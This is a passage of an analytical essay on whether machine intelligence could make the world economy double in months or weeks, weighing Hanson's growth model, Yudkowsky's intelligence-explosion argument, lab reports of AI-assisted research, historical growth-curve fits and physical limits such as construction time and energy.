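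Learning by doing is a special case of the research equation, with output in place of research effort, λ equal to one and η equal to 1/φ. Hanson's φ of 0.23 is then an estimate of r for the whole economy, somewhat below Bloom and colleagues' one third. Likewise, ψ is an estimate of r for computers, but its value of 0.89 is far below the semiconductor estimate of about 5. Both numbers come from roughly the same history of falling prices. Hanson attributes the fall to the number of computers, which grew very fast, while the semiconductor estimate is based on the number of researchers, which grew slowly. If production experience caused most of the fall, automating chip research would have a much smaller effect than the estimate of 5 suggests.

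### When machines do both research and production

Machines that also do the production make the feedback stronger. Better technology raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. Trammell and Korinek show that growth then accelerates if

λ / (1 − κ) > η

where κ is capital's share in production and machines do all the research. This is the same as requiring r to exceed 1 − κ, the share of output that investment can't increase.

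In Hanson's economy that share is 0.48 before the switch, when it includes human labor, and 0.23 afterward. An r of one third is too low for acceleration if machines do only research. It is high enough once they also replace workers in production, even if computers never get cheaper. The margin is narrow, and Hanson's φ of 0.232 is almost exactly at the limit. With fixed factors at 5 percent of output, nearly any plausible r would be high enough. Trammell and Korinek expect a substantial period of acceleration before natural resources become a severe bottleneck, if they ever do.

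Research on AI adds another feedback loop, because better chips and better programs both increase the number of machine researchers. In *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (2025), which Trammell and Korinek cite, Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek generalize the condition to cover improvements in both chips and programs.

A simple example shows why hardware and software should be judged together. Suppose the number of chips is constant, and the effective number of machine researchers is proportional to hardware efficiency times software efficiency. Let r, the ratio of efficiency growth to the growth in research effort that supports it, be 0.5 for hardware and 0.6 for software. If research effort grew at 10 percent, hardware efficiency would grow at 5 percent and software efficiency at 6 percent. Either alone would be too little to sustain 10 percent growth in effort,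 so progress would slow down. Together they support 11 percent growth in effort, so research speeds up. This happens whenever the two values of r sum to more than one. Faster output growth would strengthen the feedback by paying for more chips.

Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Even if r were below one, automating research could therefore bring a burst of rapid progress, and researchers might use it to work out how to automate the rest of the economy.

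Several things could still hold research back. If some experiments have to be done in sequence, adding researchers eventually stops helping. Existing estimates do not rule this out, because they measure only the ratio of λ to η, which could be the same whether both are high or both are close to zero. Businesses may also lose interest in research if each invention becomes obsolete before it has repaid its cost. And research may need information that only real production generates. Even a million brilliant AI researchers would then have to wait for the economy to grow, and the feedback would again resemble Hanson's learning by doing.

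### Workers smarter than people

All these models measure machine researchers by how many people they could replace. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long argued that an "intelligence explosion" is possible, considers this the main gap in Hanson's model. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he accepts that cheap copies of human workers could make the economy double within months. But Hanson's model does not include an agent smarter than any existing human, or address whether such an agent could invent still smarter ones.

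Yudkowsky argues that agriculture, science and computers brought large gains, but human inventors could not use those gains to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than any in economic history. His other main evidence is the evolution of human ancestors. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the previous step, which suggests that improving a brain does not become drastically harder as the brain gets better.

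The speed of growth depends on the delay in feedback as well as its strength. Yudkowsky compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, rewriting a program is the fast route and building a chip factory is the slow one. This is a useful correction to the conditions on r, which determine whether growth accelerates but give very little indication of how soon.

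Hanson had answered an early version of the argument, by Yudkowsky, in September 1998, shortly before announcing the growth model. Yudkowsky assumed that computers as capable as people would take two years to double computer speeds. Running twice as fast, they would need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and computing power would become infinite after four years. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, objected that the number of hardware researchers had grown greatly over half a century without a proportional effect on the doubling time. He also doubted that putting many people to work on computers in 1700 would have achieved much.

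In the research equation, Yudkowsky's example sets λ to one and η to zero, but Hanson's evidence shows that η is positive. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't defeat it. If λ is one and r is 5, as in the semiconductor estimate, η is 0.2 and each doubling takes 57 percent as long as the one before. Computing power then becomes infinite after 4.7 years, instead of four in Yudkowsky's example. If r is one third, η is 3 and each doubling takes four times as long as the one before. The dispute is therefore about the value of r, which economists can try to estimate, though the existing estimates describe human researchers.

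Hanson wrote that there was little to discuss about smarter minds, as opposed to faster ones, because Yudkowsky had not made clear how improvements in the quality of thought would scale. In later debates, Hanson added that a first model should treat labor as a single quantity covering the number, speed and training of workers, and that conclusions about unfamiliar situations should rest on concepts researchers have tested in familiar ones. Yudkowsky replied that a single quantity hides the most important differences, since ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred could do in a century.

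Hanson gives a good reason to leave superhuman intelligence out of an estimate meant to be conservative, but it does not show that the effect is small. The growth model sets no upper limit on how fast an economy with smarter-than-human researchers could grow, and nobody has measured the relation between intelligence and invention needed to calculate one.

### What AI laboratories report

This kind of feedback should appear first at AI companies, and senior people at Google say it has begun. 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), an October news article in Chinese that draws on Business Insider, reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said AI development at the company was accelerating, with researchers and models now building the next version together. Vihan Jain leads work at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to develop its successors. Jain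 wrote that teams refining a trained model had begun to request usage of Argon, a new Gemini 4 model, instead of raw chips.

Google's safety report for Argon, which the same article quotes, more cautiously described AI as automating parts of the research cycle. Agents greatly raise efficiency and write most of the production code, but people still review code changes before submission.

By late November, DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Kavukcuoglu stressed that people would keep overseeing the process, and he did not claim that it runs by itself, as Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build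 Itself*.

These statements do not show that progress has sped up. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep progress steady, and AI can supply much of that effort without making progress faster. A faster release schedule is also weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can quickly release several versions of similar ability. The safety report describes research that is only partly automated, while the conditions on r apply only once machines can replace the researchers.

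Many researchers expect that to change soon. The same Chinese article describes a report by the AI company Gladstone AI, in which most of the researchers interviewed, largely from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, expected recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. Capability indexes would be a better measure of whether this has begun than the fraction of code that AI writes. If the indexes rose faster for several model generations while spending on computing and staff grew no faster than before, that would be evidence of the feedback that Hanson's main estimates leave out.

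## Checking the doubling time against history and against building speed

No country's economy has ever kept doubling every 18 months, and Hanson expected readers to reject the result for that reason. In separate work begun by June 1998, he fitted growth curves to two million years of world output and found that growth had twice sped up more than a hundredfold. He argued that a further jump is therefore at least possible.

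### Fitting two million years of output

Hanson used 54 estimates of world product, measured as the number of people it could support at subsistence level. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred early output from population figures. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates, starting with about 10,000 people two million years ago.

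The fitted model treats history as a few economies growing side by side, each at its own constant rate. A fast-growing economy starts out too small to notice and eventually overtakes the slower one. In one version Hanson simply adds four exponential curves. In the version he prefers, three curves combine through the formula

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where x is the output of the old economy and y that of the new one. If a is 1, the two add up. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to zero spreads it over a very long time.

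| Era | Output doubles every | Overtakes the previous era | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | Start of the data | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 0.094 |

Both versions match the data with an average error below 2 percent. Hanson reads the values of a as signs of how the eras interacted. Farming competed with hunting for land and labor and replaced it quickly, while industry and farming improved each other and the change was slower.

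World output has never doubled in 6.3 years, the doubling time for industry, but the fitted model doesn't imply that it should have by now. The model's industrial transition is so gradual that the world was only halfway through it in 2020. Growth at the halfway point is the average of the farming rate (0.1 percent a year) and the industrial rate (11 percent), or about 5.5 percent, and by 2026 it should have reached 5.7 percent.

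Actual growth is well below that. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.6 percent a year. The International Labour Organization forecast 2.8 percent for 2025. Part of the gap arises because De Long added an extra quadrupling of output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for better and more varied products, which raises growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Adding that to the 2025 forecast still gives only about 3.5 percent, so the version Hanson prefers has overpredicted growth in the years since he published it.

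### What the pattern implies for the next era

Hanson forecasts the next era by assuming that the jump to it will resemble the earlier ones. He counts three earlier jumps because he treats the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years, as an era before hunting. Each jump divided the doubling time by between 150 and 240. Dividing the present era's doubling time of 6.3 years by the same factors gives 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks.

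The close agreement among the three numbers is misleading. The version with four curves fits the data almost as well, but it gives doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. Switching to it raises the longest forecast from about two weeks to four years.

The date when the industrial era will end is even less certain. If it multiplied output by as much as the hunting or farming era did, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. A comparison with the era of brain growth gives 2072, and another way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

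Hanson checked the method by fitting both versions to the data up to 1900 and predicting the twentieth century. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the 37-fold growth in his data. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. But that version's estimate of the eventual doubling time was almost the same as with the full data, so he concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates. Because industry was already well established in 1900, the test shows that the curves can extend an existing era, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

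Hanson's 2008 essay in IEEE Spectrum gives the best-known form of the forecast. Hanson argues that because past jumps multiplied the growth rate by 60 to 250, an economy that doubles every 15 years would soon double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Starting from the fitted model's 6.3 years gives 1.3 to 5.5 weeks, which is close to the published range, so Hanson may have used that figure instead.

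According to the essay, if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would start to double every year within three years of the first noticeable change. It might then grow a millionfold in the following two years.

### How the two forecasts get mixed up

The growth model and the historical pattern use different evidence. The model's base case has a doubling time of 18 months, calculated from assumed prices and product shares. The historical fit does not model computers or the labor market, so its estimate would be the same if some other invention caused the next jump.

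Hanson encourages readers to combine the historical forecast with the growth model. His machine intelligence paper cites the forecast to show that its doubling time is not absurd, and the May 2000 version of his historical paper cites the model for the same purpose. In the 2008 essay, he first infers doubling times of weeks from history and then proposes machine workers as the likely cause. He gives three reasons why they would speed up growth but does not calculate a doubling time from those reasons.

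In a comment under Hanson's blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, a reader quotes the 18-month figure and praises him for predicting it within the next decade or two. That date comes from the historical work, whose forecasts changed repeatedly; the growth model contains no date. Hanson (1998) announced the first forecast on a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a later version of the full paper.

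| Version of the historical forecast | When the next era begins | Doubling time in the next era |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing list, June 1998 | Within about 50 years | One month to four years |
| Cited in the machine intelligence paper | Around 2025 (median) | One to two years |
| Paper, May 2000 | Within a century | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Later version of the paper | Within a century | Two weeks or less |
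| IEEE Spectrum essay, 2008 | Around 2075, on one comparison | A week to a month |

When Hanson wrote the machine intelligence paper, the growth model and the historical forecast seemed to agree closely. The model gave a doubling time of 18 months, and history suggested one to two years. By May 2000 the historical forecast was at least 30 times shorter than the model's. The model can reach a doubling time of three weeks, but only if fixed factors receive no more than about 1 percent of output. History now supports the 18-month figure only loosely, in that past growth rates have made even larger jumps.

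### The forecast for 2025

According to the machine intelligence paper, the median prediction from historical trends was that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Hanson warned of large uncertainty but did not quantify it.

Output that doubles every one to two years grows by 41 to 100 percent a year. At the 2.8 percent growth forecast for 2025, doubling takes 25 years. Nothing like the predicted transition has happened. The economy of the United States, where much of the spending on AI takes place, grew by 2.7 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026.

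This is only weak evidence against the forecast. The forecast gave the event an even chance of coming after the median date, and that date passed only a year or two ago. Slow growth today is also a poor guide to the next decade if transitions come with little warning. *Phase Transitions and AGI*, a forum essay that defends the idea of distinct eras, estimates from the two past transitions that the warning time is less than half of the old doubling time. With a doubling time of about 20 years, that is less than a decade.

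Hanson also noted that trends in hardware prices suggested cheap computers would match the processing power of the human brain at about the same date. This prediction was more accurate, since Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of 15,000 dollars for brain-equivalent hardware implies that such computers are already affordable. But growth has not sped up, so anyone who expected machine workers as soon as the hardware was cheap has to explain what else was missing.

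### What two transitions can show

Leaving out animal brains, which are not an economy, the historical argument has only two transitions to learn from. *Phase Transitions and AGI* works out how much they can tell us. It takes Hanson's estimates that output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era and 7.5 times in the farming era, and counts about 10 doublings so far in the industrial era. Suppose each doubling brings the same unknown chance that the era ends. With a standard prior that favors no particular value of that chance, the probability that the industrial era ends within the next n doublings is

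1 − (26.4/(26.4 + n))²

where 26.4 is the sum of the three counts. This gives 14 percent for the next two doublings, as the essay reports. For the next five, or about a century at the current pace, it gives 29 percent. Hanson wrote in May 2000 that a very dramatic change within a century was likely if new transitions resembled the old ones. On this calculation it is more likely not to happen, although a 29 percent chance is still far too large to ignore.

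The measured size of the jumps is also doubtful, because nobody knows how many people lived in the distant past. *Phase Transitions and AGI* mentions that the hunting era may have begun around 200,000 BC instead of two million BC. Output would then have doubled roughly every 22,000 years, and farming would have sped up growth about 25-fold instead of 250-fold. A similar jump from a doubling time of 6.3 years would shorten it to about three months.

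Roodman found a more specific problem with one of the two estimates that Hanson added to De Long's series. That estimate puts the population at half a million between one million and 500,000 BC. It comes from a 1984 paper that multiplies an inhabited area by a population density, but the paper's figures multiply to 9.65 million people, almost 20 times as many. Roodman wrote to the author, who readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error. The other estimate, of 10,000 people, comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of people alive today, and those ancestors may have been a small part of the population at the time.

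In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson suggests checking the pattern against archaeology. If the shift to farming was as smooth as the shift to industry, growth should have risen gradually from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, without the sudden burst of creativity that many archaeologists once saw around 50,000 years ago. Hanson cites stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than researchers had expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan that resembles much later ones. These finds weaken the case for a sudden burst, but they are equally compatible with growth that accelerated continuously, without separate eras.

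### Steady acceleration instead of eras

The main rival description has a single process in which a larger economy grows faster. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In Roodman's version,

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s is a constant and δ is a small rate of decay. If B is zero, growth is constant on average. If B is positive, growth keeps accelerating and output reaches infinity at a finite date.

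Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates B at 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 percent. The median date for infinite output is 2047. Other selections of data give dates from 2041 to 2060, and raising or lowering the uncertain early figures moves the date by only a few years. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than recent history suggests and could collapse as well as take off.

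A curve like this passes through both of Hanson's doubling times. If we ignore the shocks and the decay, the growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left. The economy then doubles every 18 months about four years before the end date, and every two weeks about five weeks before it.

The curve fits the present badly. By the same formula, with an end date of 2047, growth should have been 6.5 percent in 2019 and almost 9 percent in 2026. Roodman found the same weakness in his own checks. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than the model predicts, and since 1960 each observation has fallen lower in the range of predicted outcomes than the one before, because growth has not accelerated.

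Earlier curves of this kind went to infinity on dates that have already passed. Hanson's best-fitting curve, which had an average error of 10 percent, went to infinity in 2004. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to world population that went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, but population growth has been slowing for decades.

#### The dispute over the early data

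In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel found very little support for steady acceleration in growth before the Industrial Revolution. Most of the early data are extremely unreliable. A widely used series for 10,000 to 400 BC seems to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel thinks a one-time rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as steady acceleration does, so he sees less reason to expect another growth explosion.

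Paul Christiano replied that throwing out the doubtful figures removes evidence on both sides. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 would erase the apparent acceleration between ancient and medieval times, but the slow growth of that period was also one of the main arguments against steady acceleration. The remaining data, from 1500 onward, are better and show that growth clearly accelerated. Christiano adds that three separate exponential curves have more adjustable parameters than one accelerating curve, so they should fit better even if they are wrong.

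Roodman answers in a copy of the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in direct proportion to output, which corresponds to a B of 1, but any positive B leads to infinity. Roodman accepts that growth may have sped up in separate episodes and that the episodes may all be over, but he denies that this makes an explosion less likely. If Hanson's eras continued, the one after next could arrive within days, and the economy could then double in seconds.

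*A note on historical economic growth* reaches a similar view. Either reading of history makes a future jump plausible, but the case for a jump is somewhat weaker if the past consists of separate eras, because eras need not follow a regular pattern.

Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* explains that growth stopped accelerating because richer families began to have fewer children around 1880. Higher output no longer led to more people, whose ideas would have raised output further, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. Machine workers could restore this feedback, because an economy that produces more can build more of them.

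This explanation accounts for the slowdown that the accelerating curve misses. It also makes the historical argument depend on whether machines can replace people in production and research, which economists can examine. Hanson's model assumes that they can, so the historical argument becomes less independent of that model.

### How fast machines can build machines

History cannot rule out a doubling time of 18 months, or even of weeks. Construction time sets a tighter limit. Hanson's model assumes instant production, but real machine workers need chips, buildings and power plants, which other equipment has to produce. Trammell and Korinek describe full automation as machines being able to replicate themselves, so the speed of growth depends on how long a copy takes to make.

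Suppose the economy's equipment, with as many machine workers as it can use, takes one year to produce new equipment worth as much as itself. If the economy invests all its output, its equipment grows at a continuous rate of 100 percent a year and doubles in 8.3 months. If it invests half, doubling takes twice as long.

| Time for equipment to produce its own value | Doubling time if all output is invested | Doubling time if half is invested |
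|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25 months | 50 months |
| 1 year | 8 months | 17 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 weeks | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Output can grow faster than equipment for a while. Factories that now run one 40-hour shift a week could run up to 168 hours, about four times as long. Better designs can also raise what each machine produces. But once factories run all the time, further growth has to come from better technology or more equipment.

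Reproducible capital in rich countries is worth roughly three years of output, as in the top row. An economy that kept this ratio would take more than two years to double even if people consumed nothing. The doubling time in the model is below two years because the ratio falls. With the interest rates used earlier, general capital is worth 0.5/0.053, or 9.4, years of output before the switch and 0.5/0.46, or 1.1, years after it. The first number is high because Hanson includes education and training. Each unit of general capital therefore has to support almost nine times as much output as before.

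The Cobb-Douglas formula always allows this, because in it enough extra workers can make up for missing factories. Engineers would have to judge whether real factories allow it. A chip plant that already runs around the clock, for example, would gain little from more staff.

The historical forecast is much harder to reconcile with building times. To double every two weeks, even an economy that consumed nothing would have to copy all of its equipment in under three weeks. Chip plants and power stations resembling today's could not be copied that fast.

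#### Adding a construction delay

One way to change Hanson's assumption is to add a fixed delay of T years between paying for capital and using it. Investors then forgo interest during the delay, and computers lose value before they are used. General capital must therefore earn I × e^(IT) instead of I, and a machine worker must earn (I + g)P × e^((I+g)T) instead of (I + g)P.

If the interest rate is 46 percent, computer prices halve every two years and the delay is one year, the two factors are 1.6 and 2.2. Putting them into the production function gives output 14 percent as high as with instant production. The economy reaches any given level of output about 4.3 years later, or 8.6 years later with a two-year delay.

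The long-run growth rate is still 45 percent, because the two factors don't change over time. A constant delay therefore postpones fast growth without slowing it, as long as extra machine workers can always make up for scarce factories. If they can't, the copying times in the table limit growth instead.

Delays are also longer when everyone wants to build at once. GATE, a model of AI automation that Epoch AI released in 2025, represents this with adjustment costs, which make investment more expensive the faster investors try to expand. Suppose that expanding a stock of machines by 10 percent a year adds 10 percent to the price of each new machine, expanding it by 20 percent adds 20 percent, and so on. General capital growing at 4.3 percent a year would then cost about 4 percent extra, while a machine workforce growing at 80 percent a year would cost 80 percent extra. The extra cost would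 be largest just after the switch, when investors want to go from almost no machine workers to a great many.

#### What a machine worker may cost

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 model, with its constant hardware prices, shows how strongly growth depends on the cost of a digital worker. In a simplified version in which labor's share is two-thirds and equipment does not wear out, the growth rate is

0.53 × saving rate × (y/k) × (k/c)^(2/3)

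where y is output per worker today, k is equipment per worker, and c is the cost of a digital worker. The number 0.53 comes from dividing investment between workers and equipment in the best proportion. Suppose that y is 180,000 dollars, roughly the American level, that k is three times as much, and that people save a fifth of output.

| Cost of a digital worker | Growth of output per year |
|---|---|
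| $15,000 | 38% |
| $50,000 | 17% |
| $150,000 | 8% |
| $500,000 | 4% |

The first row agrees with Erdil and Besiroglu's finding that growth would exceed 30 percent at that cost. In this version, a digital worker has to cost less than about 22,000 dollars for growth to reach 30 percent. This limit covers everything the worker needs, including its share of the data center and power supply, and a body if the job requires one. Fast-aging hardware would lower the limit, because some investment would only replace old machines.

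The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that growth in such models continues forever only if returns to scale are exactly constant. If returns are even slightly diminishing, the economy eventually slows down.

That is correct, but the slowdown may take a long time. If fixed factors have a share of 5 percent, capital must grow about a millionfold before the growth rate halves. The objection is also weaker against Hanson's model, which already assumes diminishing returns and gets most of its growth from falling computer prices. It would apply if those prices stopped falling.

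Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation, bottlenecks in production, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and slow automation. They think most of these are unlikely to be decisive on their own, but they leave some questions open, such as regulation and physical bottlenecks. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible but nobody should be highly confident of it.

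#### Growth in computing capacity

AI hardware is already growing faster than the whole economy would in Hanson's model. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for growth in computing capacity is 2.6-fold a year, which means a doubling every nine months. Performance per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year. Spending accounts for the rest, growing 1.7-fold a year and doubling in about 15 months.

This shows that the chip industry can expand quickly while it is small compared with the rest of the economy, which supplies its money, electricity and skilled workers. A sector that starts at 1 percent of output and doubles every 15 months would be as large as today's whole economy in a little over eight years. Long before then, it would have to produce its own power plants and construction equipment at the same pace. The 2026 rise in rents for Nvidia's H100 chips suggests that supply already has trouble keeping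 up with demand.

### How long fast growth could last

Physics limits how long even a fast-building economy can keep doubling. Roodman points out that the flow of energy from the sun and the Earth's interior ultimately caps what an economy on Earth can produce. People now use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, which leaves room for about 12 doublings if energy use grows as fast as output.

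Twelve doublings take about 300 years at a doubling time of 25 years, 18 years at Hanson's 18 months, and less than six months at two weeks. More efficient machines or energy from beyond the Earth would allow more doublings. In the historical paper, Hanson likewise expected the economy to reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most. Even an era in which the economy doubled only every two years, and which lasted for 20 doublings, would be over in 40 years.
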